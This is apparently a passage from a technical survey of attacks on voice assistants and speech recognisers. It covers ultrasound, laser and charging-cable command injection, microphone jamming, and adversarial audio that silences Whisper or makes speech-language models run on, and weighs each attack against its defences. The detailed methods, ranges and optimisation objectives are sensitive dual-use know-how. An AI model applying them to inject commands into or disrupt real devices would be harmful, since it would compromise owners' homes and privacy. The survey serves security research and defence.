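The researchers also played samples over the air to seven of the ten transcription systems, with a microphone about 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. They counted a test as a failure if the system got even one word wrong. Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 samples correctly. Google's service and Microsoft's Bing each transcribed four out of four, Houndify and IBM's service three each, and Wit.ai two. The results for the seventh system, Kaldi-DNN, are inconsistent. The table lists four successes out of four, but according to the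 text, all the initial samples failed and only less distorted ones worked.

In all these tests, the researchers recorded the sound and then submitted the recording as a file, so they tested the effect of a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, but not a finished product such as an Amazon Echo. Results on finished products may be very different. In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, hidden commands worked on the services that accept files but rarely on consumer assistants.

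The evidence about human listeners is weaker than in the earlier studies, because Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argued that online surveys leave too much uncontrolled, including the listeners' age, hearing and equipment, and instead cited research on human hearing and published their samples. Those criticisms are fair, but general findings about hearing cannot show how many people would understand a particular recording. On the website with the samples, they withhold the text of one command because listeners can understand the audio as soon as they know the text.

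### Targeted from the start, but audible

All these attacks were targeted. The 2015 attack already worked over the air against a commercial phone assistant without access to its model, and the white-box version came a year later. This is further evidence against the claim that research moved from disruption to control.

The main weakness is that people can hear the sound. Vaidya and colleagues accepted this and argued that people almost always ignore unexplained electronic noises, even in quiet offices. They did not test this, and none of the studies checked whether an unsuspecting person would become suspicious if a nearby phone lit up or answered after a burst of noise. The high tones in the 2019 attack may even be painful. Later researchers tried to remove the audible noise, for example by sending commands as ultrasound.

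### Defences

Carlini and colleagues examined several defences. A device can beep when it accepts a command, and their calculations suggested that an attacker would find it nearly impossible to cancel the beep with another sound. But users often ignore warnings, and a beep doesn't help if nobody is there to hear it. A device could also ask the user to solve an audio puzzle that is supposed to be hard for computers. But Google's recogniser solved more than half of the puzzles from one provider and more than two thirds of Google's own.

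Another defence slightly degrades all incoming audio, on the theory that garbled commands are already barely recognisable to the software. Deleting a random 8% of the samples in each recording reduced the share of garbled sentences that Google transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by only about 1%. Deleting 20% reduced the share to 7% but lowered normal accuracy by about 14%. The milder filter still let through almost two thirds of the commands that had worked before, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it describes such filters as "effectively eliminating" hidden commands.

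The most successful defence was a classifier trained to distinguish normal from garbled speech. It caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. On 51 white-box commands, a type absent from its training data, it caught only 69%. A new way of garbling speech might evade it more often, and the researchers did not test an attacker who designs commands to get past it.

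Abdullah and colleagues tested voice-activity detection as a defence, but it found speech in all 36 of their garbled files, so it would not have blocked them. They thought a more promising defence was to check whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker, for example by looking for very low frequencies that human voices lack. They did not test this, and they warned that false alarms could annoy users. If this check works, it could also block plain commands from a television, which a detector of garbled speech would let through.

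## Commands carried by ultrasound and light, from 2017

Garbled commands had to be loud, so anyone nearby could hear them. In 2017 two research groups shifted ordinary spoken commands to ultrasound, frequencies above the 20,000 Hz limit of human hearing, and phones and smart speakers carried them out. Zhang and colleagues, one of the groups, write that Vaidya and colleagues had thought a device could not receive a voice at such frequencies. The device's low-pass filter should remove ultrasound, but the microphone comes before the filter and creates a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies, which the filter lets through.

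### Why a microphone records what people cannot hear

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the air pressure. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly from this, and Zhang and colleagues approximate the deviation with a squared term. For an input s, the output is

A · s + B · s²

The first term dominates at normal volumes and leaves every frequency where it was. The second creates new frequencies. Suppose a loudspeaker plays two inaudible tones, at 25 and 26 kHz. With a = 2π · 25,000 · t and b = 2π · 26,000 · t, the input is cos a + cos b, and its square is

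(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½ cos 2a + ½ cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(b − a)

The right side contains a constant and tones at 50, 52, 51 and 1 kHz. The low-pass filter removes the three high tones along with the original two, but the 1 kHz tone lies in the middle of the speech range and passes through. People in the room don't hear it because it arises inside the device.

Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, derive the effect from two tones in the same way. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that amplifiers and protective diodes in the analogue-to-digital converter can produce the effect as well as the microphone.

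Speech contains many frequencies at once, so attackers use amplitude modulation, the method behind AM radio. They vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, in step with the waveform m of the command. If c stands for the carrier's phase, the transmitted signal is (1 + m) cos c, and squaring it gives

(1 + m)² cos² c = (½ + m + ½m²)(1 + cos 2c)

The filter removes everything multiplied by cos 2c, which lies far above the speech range. The constant ½ carries no sound, so this leaves m + m²/2, the original command plus a distortion term.

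Defenders can look for this distortion. If the command were a single tone of strength d, between 0 and 1, the term m²/2 would add a tone of strength d²/4 at twice the frequency. At full strength (d = 1), the extra tone is a quarter as strong as the command. Modulating at d = 0.2 reduces that ratio to 5% but also makes the recovered command five times weaker, so an attacker loses range by making the distortion harder to detect.

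Real speech leaves further traces when it is squared. Squaring the sum of two tones at 200 and 230 Hz produces a tone at 30 Hz, which is below the normal range of a voice. The squared term is also never negative, so it makes the waveform lopsided. If it adds 0.5 at each peak, peaks of +1 and −1 become +1.5 and −0.5.

### The first demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, in a laboratory with about 55 decibels of background noise. They counted a command as successful only if the system got every word right. The attack worked to some extent on every device. It worked least well on the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke up when the loudspeaker was 2 centimetres away but did not recognise any further command.

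The maximum distance depended mostly on the hardware. Siri recognised commands from up to 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s, 111 on an Apple Watch, 7.5 on an iPhone 5s and 4 on an iPhone 6s. Background noise also made commands less reliable. With an Apple Watch 20 centimetres away, "turn on airplane mode" worked every time at office noise levels, 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels.

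Siri was also supposed to respond only to its owner's voice. The researchers trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice and then tried "Hey Siri" in 89 others, 35 of which woke the phone. Once awake, it accepted commands in any voice.

Song and Mittal tested an Android phone and an Amazon Echo in a closed meeting room of about 6.5 by 4 metres, repeating one command 50 times on each device. The phone obeyed all 50 times from 3 metres away, and the Echo obeyed 40 times (80%) from 2 metres. They attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone. Because they tested only one unit of each device, with one command each, the results show only that the attack was repeatable in that room.

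Both groups aimed from the start to deliver a chosen command. Earlier the same year, Roy and others had used the same microphone flaw in BackDoor, a system that sent data to microphones and jammed them. With this flaw, disruption came only about two months before control, and BackDoor's data channel was already precise.

### Reaching across a room

An attacker can reach farther by increasing the power. In open space, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance and proportional to the square root of the power, so the range should also grow with that square root. Song and Mittal measured the maximum range at five power levels, and their results follow this rule. The predictions in the table are calculated from the measurement at 9.2 watts.

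| Power | Phone, measured | Phone, predicted | Echo, measured | Echo, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 W | 222 cm | – | 145 cm | – |
| 11.8 W | 255 cm | 251 cm | 168 cm | 164 cm |
| 14.8 W | 277 cm | 282 cm | 187 cm | 184 cm |
| 18.7 W | 313 cm | 317 cm | 213 cm | 207 cm |
| 23.7 W | 354 cm | 356 cm | 239 cm | 233 cm |

At this rate, reaching the phone from 10 metres would take about 190 watts, and more in practice because air absorbs ultrasound. The loudspeaker is a worse problem because its response also has a squared term, which turns part of the ultrasound back into an audible command. Doubling the amplitude of the ultrasound makes this leakage four times as strong, so at high enough power people in the room hear it.

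Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) tried to extend the range of these attacks in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, which has the same main title as Song and Mittal's paper. They put the limit of earlier attacks on an Amazon Echo at 5 feet (1.5 metres), because reaching farther made the sound audible. Song and Mittal had reported 2.39 metres for the Echo, but they did not describe a listening test, so some of their signals may have been faintly audible.

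*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the solution as splitting the signal into narrow frequency bands and playing them through an array of 61 loudspeakers. The squared term in a loudspeaker can combine only the frequencies it plays. If its band is 200 Hz wide, the differences between those frequencies are all below 200 Hz, where hearing is less sensitive and little of the command remains intelligible. The full command forms only at the victim's microphone, where all the bands meet. Some leakage remained, and Sugawara and colleagues put the array's maximum range at 7.62 metres in open space, and less through windows and other barriers.

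Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) report in *MetaGuardian* that an improved version of DolphinAttack achieved 100% success at 19.8 metres, compared with 50% at 7.62 metres for the array. The two figures come from different equipment and targets, so they don't show that one method is better. Sugawara and colleagues still described 7.62 metres as the state of the art in 2020, a year after the improved DolphinAttack appeared.

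### Tables, ordinary loudspeakers and charging cables

Instead of adding power, SurfingAttack (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sends ultrasound through a solid surface such as a tabletop. The vibrations reach a phone lying on the table, and its microphone recovers the command through the same squared term. The source can be out of sight and needs no clear path through the air. But the phone must be resting on the surface, so the attack does not work on a phone in a pocket or a hand.

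Ultrasound attacks also need conspicuous equipment, because most consumer loudspeakers play ultrasound badly. NUIT, short for "Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan" (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023), instead uses frequencies near the upper edge of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can still produce. An attacker can then hide commands in audio that the victim's own device plays. Ning and colleagues centred their reproduction of NUIT on 18 kHz and cite a success rate above 80% at 3.8 metres for the original attack.

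NUIT's main limit is the narrow range of usable frequencies. Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. They also expected carriers below 20 kHz to fail, because the low-pass filter would let part of the original signal through and spoil the recovered command. At the upper end, a loudspeaker fed 48,000 samples a second cannot play anything above 24 kHz. The attacker must fit the command between these limits. The victim's device must also play the attacker's audio loudly enough for a microphone to pick it up.

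VRIFLE (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses ultrasound to deliver a perturbation while the user is speaking, rather than a complete command. The microphone adds the perturbation to the speech, and the recogniser transcribes the mixture as something the user did not say. Because people do not hear the perturbation, it can be much stronger than in most adversarial examples. However, the attack works only while someone is talking, and the attacker cannot know in advance exactly what the person will say or when. The perturbation therefore has to work across different sentences and timings. It also has to survive distortion in the microphone.

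In *GhostTalk*, Wang, Guo and Yan (2022) bypassed the phone's microphone by sending commands through the charging port. Newer phones accept headphones through this port, so a charging cable can also carry a microphone signal. They replaced the cable of a rented power bank with one that fed a recorded command into the phone as an electrical signal, and they report 100% success on nine phones. The cable also imitates the button on a headset, which wakes the assistant without the owner's voice, and it lets the attacker hear the assistant's answers. Background noise has no effect because the command travels through the cable.

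The attacker has to tamper with the power bank beforehand, and the victim has to rent it and leave the phone alone while it charges. The paper presents GhostTalk as the first interactive attack on phone assistants, one in which the attacker can both speak and listen. But the subtitle of the earlier SurfingAttack paper already described an "interactive hidden attack", and the two papers share an author.

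### Light instead of sound

Sugawara and colleagues found that microphones also respond to light. When they varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and pointed it at a microphone's opening, the microphone produced the corresponding voltage.

To find out why microphones respond to light, the researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the small chip that converts the diaphragm's movement into a voltage. Light creates a current in the chip, and that signal disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. Light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably because it made the diaphragm vibrate. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in a complete device.

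The researchers tested 17 devices, requiring each to recognise four different commands three times in a row. At 30 centimetres, with motorised mirrors aiming the beam, the power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. At 5 milliwatts, the American legal limit for consumer laser pointers, the Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus both passed the test at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. Even at 60 milliwatts, the attack on phones worked only up to 5 metres for the Galaxy S9 and Google Pixel 2 and up to 10 metres for the iPhone XR.

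Success fell sharply near the maximum range. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, which would have blocked most of an ultrasonic signal. The attack requires careful aim and a clear line of sight. The owner may also notice the device light up or hear it reply, although the attacker can start by telling it to lower its volume.

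At the time, an attacker who got a command through met few other obstacles. Smart speakers let unfamiliar voices unlock doors, and the four phones and tablets tested checked who was speaking only during the wake-up phrase. On each of them, at least one of 18 synthetic voices passed this check. One smart lock asked for a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so an attacker could try every four-digit code by voice in about 36 hours. These weaknesses would help an attacker using ultrasound just as much.

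### Detecting the attacks

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not pick up ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues thought the iPhone 6 Plus came close to this, because their attack worked poorly on it. They also proposed a circuit that would detect a modulated carrier before the low-pass filter, recover the hidden command and subtract it from the recording. Both defences require new hardware, so they cannot protect devices already in people's homes.

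Software can instead look for the distortion. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", five played normally and five recovered from ultrasound. It labelled all 14 test recordings correctly. With so few recordings, its true accuracy could be as low as about 77%, and the test covered only one phrase.

Differences between microphones make such detectors less reliable. Ning and colleagues recorded one ultrasonic command 30 times on several devices and measured three features used by Roy and colleagues' detector: power, similarity to a delayed copy of the signal, and lopsidedness. Lopsidedness varied by up to 81% between devices, so the detector classified the attack as genuine speech on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and calibrating the detector separately for each device might have improved its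 results.

Light would probably evade these detectors. In Sugawara and colleagues' measurements, the microphone's output rose in proportion to the changes in brightness, and a test tone came through without noticeable distortion, so there would be no m²/2 term to detect.

A device with several microphones can compare what each one receives. EarArray (2021) does this for ultrasound. According to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), it relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, whereas Ning and colleagues say it uses differences in timing.

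If the survey is right, the defence should weaken as the source moves farther away. With two microphones 7 centimetres apart and the nearer one half a metre from the source, normal speech would be about 1.1 decibels quieter at the farther microphone. A command recovered from ultrasound would be about 2.3 decibels quieter, because it depends on the square of the pressure. With the source 5 metres away, these differences shrink to about 0.1 and 0.2 decibels, which room echoes could easily hide. Air absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech, which would widen the gap somewhat.

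Comparing the signals from several microphones looks more promising against lasers, since a narrow beam hits only one microphone. All the devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested had several microphones but accepted commands that reached just one. An attacker could respond with a wider beam, as the researchers did from about 10 metres with a modified laser flashlight whose spot covered an entire Google Home. An opaque barrier that lets sound bend around it would be harder to defeat. A device could also ask a random question before it acts, but this would annoy users, and an attacker who can hear the question might answer it.

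### Blocking ultrasound at newer devices

MetaGuardian, the defence by Ning and colleagues, is a 3D-printed cover that blocks ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. It contains small cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency,

f = v / (4(h + r))

where v is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 3.5 millimetres, the cavity resonates at about 24.5 kHz. An ordinary cavity of this type absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering the range from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. The researchers placed three cavities just 0.1 millimetres apart so that they would influence one another and absorb wider bands. In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through.

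Researchers fitted covers to nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, and reproduced DolphinAttack, NUIT and Roy and colleagues' attack. The covers stopped every attempt at the maximum distances reported for the original attacks, and more than 93% at half a metre. In a separate test, the devices still recognised every normal command.

The long-range results are weak evidence that the covers work. Ning and colleagues used a 3-watt ultrasonic speaker and did not clearly report how often the attacks worked on uncovered devices at the same distances, so the attack at 19.8 metres might have failed even without a cover. The laser test is also indirect, because the researchers measured how much light the cover blocked but did not try to inject a command. They acknowledge that an attacker could switch between frequencies to get around the filter, and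 that the cover could interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. The cover also does not protect against electromagnetic attacks, which do not rely on sound travelling through the air.

The same tests suggest that newer devices can still be vulnerable. A few attacks at half a metre succeeded despite the cover, so at least one of the nine devices still turned ultrasound into a command that its assistant recognised. The phones that misclassified a recovered command as genuine speech must also have recorded it clearly enough to analyse. Neither result shows how far away an attacker could stand, or how many of the nine would carry out the commands without a cover. The tests took place mostly in a quiet laboratory and used a visible amplifier and ultrasonic speaker. Ning and colleagues consider such equipment hard to hide at close range.

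## Attacks that make recognition fail, from 2017

An attacker who only wants a voice system to fail doesn't need it to recognise a particular command. Recognition can fail because noise drowns out the speech in the microphone, or because the software transcribes the wrong words, transcribes nothing, or keeps computing long after it should have stopped. These failures all deny service to legitimate users, but the attacks exploit different parts of the system, so a defence against one may not stop another. The same attacks can also protect people by preventing a recogniser from transcribing their private conversations.

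### Drowning out speech with ultrasound

An ordinary jammer plays loud noise that everyone in the room can hear. *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) jams microphones with inaudible ultrasound instead, using the same microphone flaw that DolphinAttack used two months later to send commands. Separate loudspeakers play different ultrasonic signals, which combine into noise at speech frequencies only inside the microphone.

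The ultrasound also makes the microphone less sensitive. Microphones commonly reduce their amplification when a loud sound arrives, to keep the signal within the range the converter can measure. This automatic gain control responds to the ultrasound before the low-pass filter removes it. Roy and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two audible tones. When they made one tone louder, the recorded level of the other fell by 25 decibels, to about one eighteenth of its original amplitude.

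To test the jammer, the researchers used one phone as a hidden microphone and another to play the 2,000 most common English words, slightly louder than normal conversation. With the microphone up to 3.5 metres away, seven listeners and the Sphinx recogniser identified fewer than 15% of the words. Audible white noise would have had to reach 97 decibels, about as loud as a jackhammer, to have the same effect. Whole sentences might be easier to recover, because the isolated words gave the listeners and the software no context.

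Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, found that such jammers work mainly in the direction they face. They tested a $750 commercial jammer and a copy of the BackDoor array. For both, the jamming signal was 25 to 30 decibels weaker in other directions. Even within the main beam, a change of two degrees could alter the signal by 5 to 10 decibels, because sound waves from neighbouring ultrasonic emitters partly cancel each other at some angles. With the commercial jammer pointed straight at a phone, the word error rate was almost 100%. At angles above 50 degrees, it was between 30% and 40%, barely worse than the 30% without jamming. A jammer of this type is therefore unreliable if the user doesn't know where the microphone is.

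The researchers' solution was a bracelet with 24 emitters facing in all directions. It still had blind spots, but they moved with the wearer's arm. When volunteers pointed, waved or rotated a hand, the word error rate at a microphone in a blind spot rose to between 70% and 92%. In a longer test with six wearers and four phones about a metre away, the rate was between 75% and 100%. The researchers ran each recording through five recognisers and counted only the best transcript, which favoured the eavesdropper.

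Covering the phone with a T-shirt, a tissue or a plastic bag made little difference to the bracelet's jamming. A paper box or a plastic case weakened the jamming considerably but also muffled the speech.

### Removing what people barely need

The first attacks that used gradients against neural speech recognisers appeared in 2017 and aimed to raise the word error rate. Attacks that produced a chosen transcript followed in 2018, as Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) recount in *Muting Whisper*. Among adversarial examples, disruption therefore came before control, which gives Chang and colleagues' claim some support. However, garbled commands with a chosen meaning had already appeared in 2015.

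The Kenansville attack causes recognition errors without gradients or any knowledge of the model. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues designed it in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) for a dissident who wants to evade automatic transcription of phone calls. The name comes from a model that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

The method splits a recording into components, such as its frequencies, and discards the weakest ones. Suppose a sound has four components with amplitudes of 10, 6, 1 and 0.5. Discarding everything below 2 removes half the components but less than 1% of the energy, because energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude. People can usually still understand the speech, but the recogniser may fail to transcribe it correctly if it has learned to depend on the weak components.

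The attacker wants to discard as little of the audio as possible. If the recogniser still transcribes the speech correctly, the algorithm raises the threshold. If the transcript is wrong, it lowers the threshold to restore some quality. Each query halves the range left to search, so 15 queries are enough to choose among 2¹⁵ = 32,768 thresholds.

Abdullah and colleagues tried this on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. They eventually made each of the five transcription systems in this test get at least 85% of the words wrong, with audio they considered comprehensible. They counted audio as comprehensible if its distortion was no greater than the average caused by compression in older mobile networks, which is only a rough guide to what people understand. In a listening test, 61 people also transcribed a phone conversation of about a minute, and the altered passages made no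 statistically significant difference to their transcriptions.

Discarding half the components in just 31 milliseconds of a sentence, about the length of one phoneme, could make the recogniser mistranscribe a word and sometimes the words after it. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds, and the researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on their regular frequency patterns.

The method also worked on calls over a mobile network, but the dissident would still face problems. Any wrong word counts as a success in the tests, but to evade a keyword search the dissident needs the recogniser to get the keyword itself wrong. The dissident also cannot query the government's recogniser, so must rely on audio tuned on another system working there too. The evidence that it would is indirect. The researchers estimated the chance of transfer by checking whether samples made for one model were at least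 as distorted as the average successful sample for the other. Two models can fail on different samples with the same amount of distortion, so this estimate could be too high or too low.

### Searching by evolution

An attacker who can query the recogniser can also search for errors by trial and selection. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani used this approach against DeepSpeech and Kaldi in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018). An evolutionary search scores many randomly altered copies of a recording, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. Here the search has two goals, to make the transcript wrong and to keep the sound close to the original. It keeps a copy if no other copy is better on one goal and at least as good on the other.

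Khare and colleagues report that the attack raised word error rates by up to 980%. If this is a relative increase, it would take a recogniser from an error rate of 5% to 54%. The altered recordings had an acoustic similarity of 0.98 to the originals, but this score does not measure what a listener would notice. The researchers also used the same framework for targeted attacks.

The main drawback of such searches is the number of queries they need. Abdullah and colleagues wrote that earlier black-box attacks with genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary search, took hundreds of thousands of queries and days of computing for one sample. A commercial service could notice that many requests from one customer. An attacker who plays the perturbation while someone else speaks also has to line it up with the speech. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary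 multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) searched for perturbations that still work when they start slightly early or late.

### Music that hides the wake-up word

A voice assistant that misses its wake-up word doesn't transcribe the command that follows. Li, Qu and Li (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, created background music that stopped Amazon's Alexa from detecting its name. They had no access to Alexa's detector, so they built an imitation based on published research and optimised the music to defeat it, simulating variations in how the sound might reach the device.

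When they played the music near a real Alexa device, its F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. This score combines precision P, the share of activations that were correct, with recall R, the share of wake-up words that the device detected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If every activation was correct, the scores mean that detection fell from about 86% of wake-up words to about 6%. Ordinary music at the same volume had less effect, so loudness alone did not cause the drop. An owner would probably notice that Alexa had stopped responding but might not suspect the music.

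### Rebuilding a voice with errors in it

All these perturbations change the sound wave directly, and defenders have learned to filter them out or train models to ignore them. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, instead alter a more abstract description of the speech. An encoder E, trained on large amounts of speech, converts a recording x into features that describe its sounds. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the features, and a vocoder V, software that generates sound from such features, turns the result back into speech:

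x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most 10% of ‖E(x)‖

The attacker adjusts δ to make the correct transcript less likely on Whisper-small, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's recogniser. This raised the model's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. The vocoder itself caused little of this increase, since the rate was only 6.6% when the researchers removed the goal of causing errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with an error rate of 5.47%.

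The result on Whisper-small is white-box, because the attacker optimised the audio on that model. The same audio was less effective on models not used in the optimisation, but it still produced word error rates of about 53% on Whisper-large, and 40% and 42% on two recognisers with a different design.

In June 2026 Liao and colleagues also reported a test over the air. They played 100 utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker, recorded them on smartphones and had a recogniser transcribe the recordings. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean utterances and 78.23% for the attacked ones, a difference far too large for the loudspeaker, the room or the phones to explain. But the test took place indoors, with the phones facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed, and the researchers left other distances, rooms and levels of background noise for later work. The attacker also supplied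 the whole recording, whereas someone trying to disrupt another person's live speech cannot rebuild it before it reaches the microphone.

### Silencing Whisper

If Whisper's decoder produces its end-of-text token right after the initial instructions, the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues looked for a short sound s that would cause this whenever someone placed it in front of a recording. In simplified notation, they searched for the sound that would

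maximise over s: Σ log P(first token = end of text | s followed by xⱼ), summed over all training recordings xⱼ

Because the sum covers many recordings, the same sound works on speech it was not optimised for. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds and probably resembles quiet static. The researchers made a separate one for each of eight Whisper models, from "tiny" to "medium". On new recordings from the same collection of audiobooks, these sounds silenced 97.8% to 99.7% of samples, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

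The sounds also silenced more than 92% of samples from TED talks, British television and another collection of read speech. They failed mostly on long recordings, but still shortened those transcripts. The sounds were much less effective when the models were translating. The sound for the medium model silenced only 10.5% of French recordings, compared with 99.9% for the tiny model.

This attack causes denial of service, but it is targeted because it succeeds only if the transcript is empty. It is also white-box and digital. An attacker in a room would have to play the sound just before the victim spoke, and echoes might make the attack fail.

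Raina and colleagues, who did not test Whisper-large, concluded that a sound was unlikely to work on a model it was not made for. In their 2026 comparison, Liao and colleagues played a sound made for Whisper-small to Whisper-large and two older recognisers, and found that such attacks mostly transferred poorly to the older two. Neither group made a silencing sound for Whisper-large or for a recogniser newer than Whisper. The success rate of over 97% therefore applies to smaller models from 2022, and there is no comparable figure for current recognisers.

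### Making the model run on

Haque, Shah and colleagues took the opposite approach in *SlothSpeech* (2023). They added a perturbation that makes the end token less likely, so the recogniser keeps producing text. They tested the attack on Whisper and two other recognisers, measured each model's output tokens and running time, and compared the results with those for random noise. They call SlothSpeech the first denial-of-service attack on speech recognition models, which is true only if the term means exhausting the computer that runs the model.

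A small change in the probability of stopping can have a large effect. If a model stops after each token with a constant probability p, the chance that it stops at exactly token t is (1 − p)^(t−1) · p. The average length is then

Σ t · (1 − p)^(t−1) · p = 1/p, summed over t from 1 upwards

An attacker who lowers p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of continuing at each step only from 90% to 99%, but increases the average output from 10 tokens to 100.

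*Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea to speech-language models, which answer a spoken question instead of transcribing it. The perturbation lengthens the answer by lowering the probability of the end token, especially late in the answer, though much of the extra output is silence. It also keeps the model's internal representation of the question close to the original, so that the answer still makes sense.

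The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens and counted an attack as successful if the model reached that limit. On LFM2.5-Audio, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 87% of attacks succeeded, and the average answer grew from 198 to 942 tokens. If the model were equally likely to stop at every token, these averages would correspond to a drop in that probability from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 6,000. Random noise raised the average only to 206 tokens.

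The published formula for expected length looks wrong. It uses a sum like the one above, but stops at the token limit and leaves out the answers that reach it. With p = 0.001 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 273 tokens, while the true average is 641. Removing this part of the optimisation in a separate test reduced the success rate only from 84% to 79%, so it mattered little to the result.

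The attack is hard to carry out in practice. It needs the model's gradients, and perturbations made for one model reached the limit on another in only 7% to 13% of cases. The perturbation is also small, about three of the smallest steps that a 16-bit audio file can represent. Random noise of a similar size and MP3 compression each weakened the attack. Ordinary room noise would probably destroy it, so the demonstrated threat is to services that run an openly available model and accept audio files.

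Simply limiting the length of the output removes much of the remaining danger. With the limit of 1,024 tokens, the average attacked answer was less than five times as long as a normal one. A limit of 400 would reduce that to about twice the normal length, but would cut off some legitimate answers. Transcription services can set a tighter limit than services that answer questions, because a person can say only so many words in a ten-second recording, while a short question can need a long answer.

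An attacker may not need a perturbation. Cheng and colleagues also tried spoken versions of two attacks designed for text models, which use unusually complicated requests to provoke long answers. One raised the average answer length to 546 tokens and the other to 496. Limiting the length of each answer doesn't stop someone from sending more requests, so a service also needs a limit per user.

A real voice service failed by accident from too many requests at Meta's Connect conference in September 2025. During a live demonstration of the company's smart glasses, the assistant stopped responding properly to a chef who had asked it for help with a recipe. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later said that the chef's command had started the assistant on every pair of the glasses in the building, and that Meta had directed all their traffic to one development server, which became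 overloaded. By Meta's account, the cause was the number of devices that responded, not the length of their answers, and nobody had altered any audio. The accident is therefore more like the Burger King commercial than *SlothSpeech*, but it shows that one voice can overload a service if it activates enough devices.

### Retraining and filtering

To defend a recogniser, developers can train it on attacked recordings (adversarial training) or filter the audio before transcription. Liao and colleagues compared several attacks on Whisper-small with and without such defences. The table gives word error rates for English speech, with a range for adversarial training because four versions of it were tested.

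| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% |
| *Muting Whisper* | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% |
| *SlothSpeech* | 39.5% | 8.7–9.4% | 14.9% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the silencing sound and lowered normal accuracy by about one percentage point. But the researchers optimised every attack on the original model before testing it on the retrained ones. An attacker with access to a retrained model could look for a new silencing sound, and the table does not show how hard that would be. The table also understates the effect of *SlothSpeech*, which is designed to produce long output rather than wrong words.

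### Protection against eavesdropping

Several of these researchers present their attacks as a way to protect privacy. Jamming hides speech from both people and software. Kenansville and the silencing sound leave the speech intelligible to people, so they protect privacy only if nobody listens to the recording. That may be enough against mass surveillance, where there are too many calls for people to monitor.

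A speaker seeking protection from eavesdropping has a harder task than most attackers, because they must choose a perturbation before they speak, without knowing which recogniser the eavesdropper will use, and cannot see whether it worked. The eavesdropper can keep the recording and try again with another model, perhaps one released later. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that transcribing the audio with several different models would defend against their method, though they consider this expensive and rare. An eavesdropper who knows about the silencing sound could also cut off the first second of the recording. And because Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, one sound at the start would probably not silence a long conversation.

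Jamming avoids some of these problems because it damages the recording itself, which leaves less speech for a later model to recover. Better noise removal might still help an eavesdropper. Roy and colleagues note that an eavesdropper with several microphones may be able to separate the voice from the jamming signal. Chen and colleagues argue that wearing the jammer as a bracelet makes this harder because the noise and the voice come from almost the same place.

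A jammer also affects every microphone within range, including those that people depend on. Roy and colleagues warned that a jammer could disable hearing aids, and that robbers could use one to stop victims from calling the emergency services. Chen and colleagues think a wearer would notice accidental jamming and switch the bracelet off, but someone whose emergency alarm has stopped picking up their voice may not know why. The bracelet also affects the wearer's own phone. In early tests, wearers could make a call with the jammer on only if they shielded their mouth and the phone's microphone with one hand.

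## Audio altered to produce a chosen transcript, from 2018

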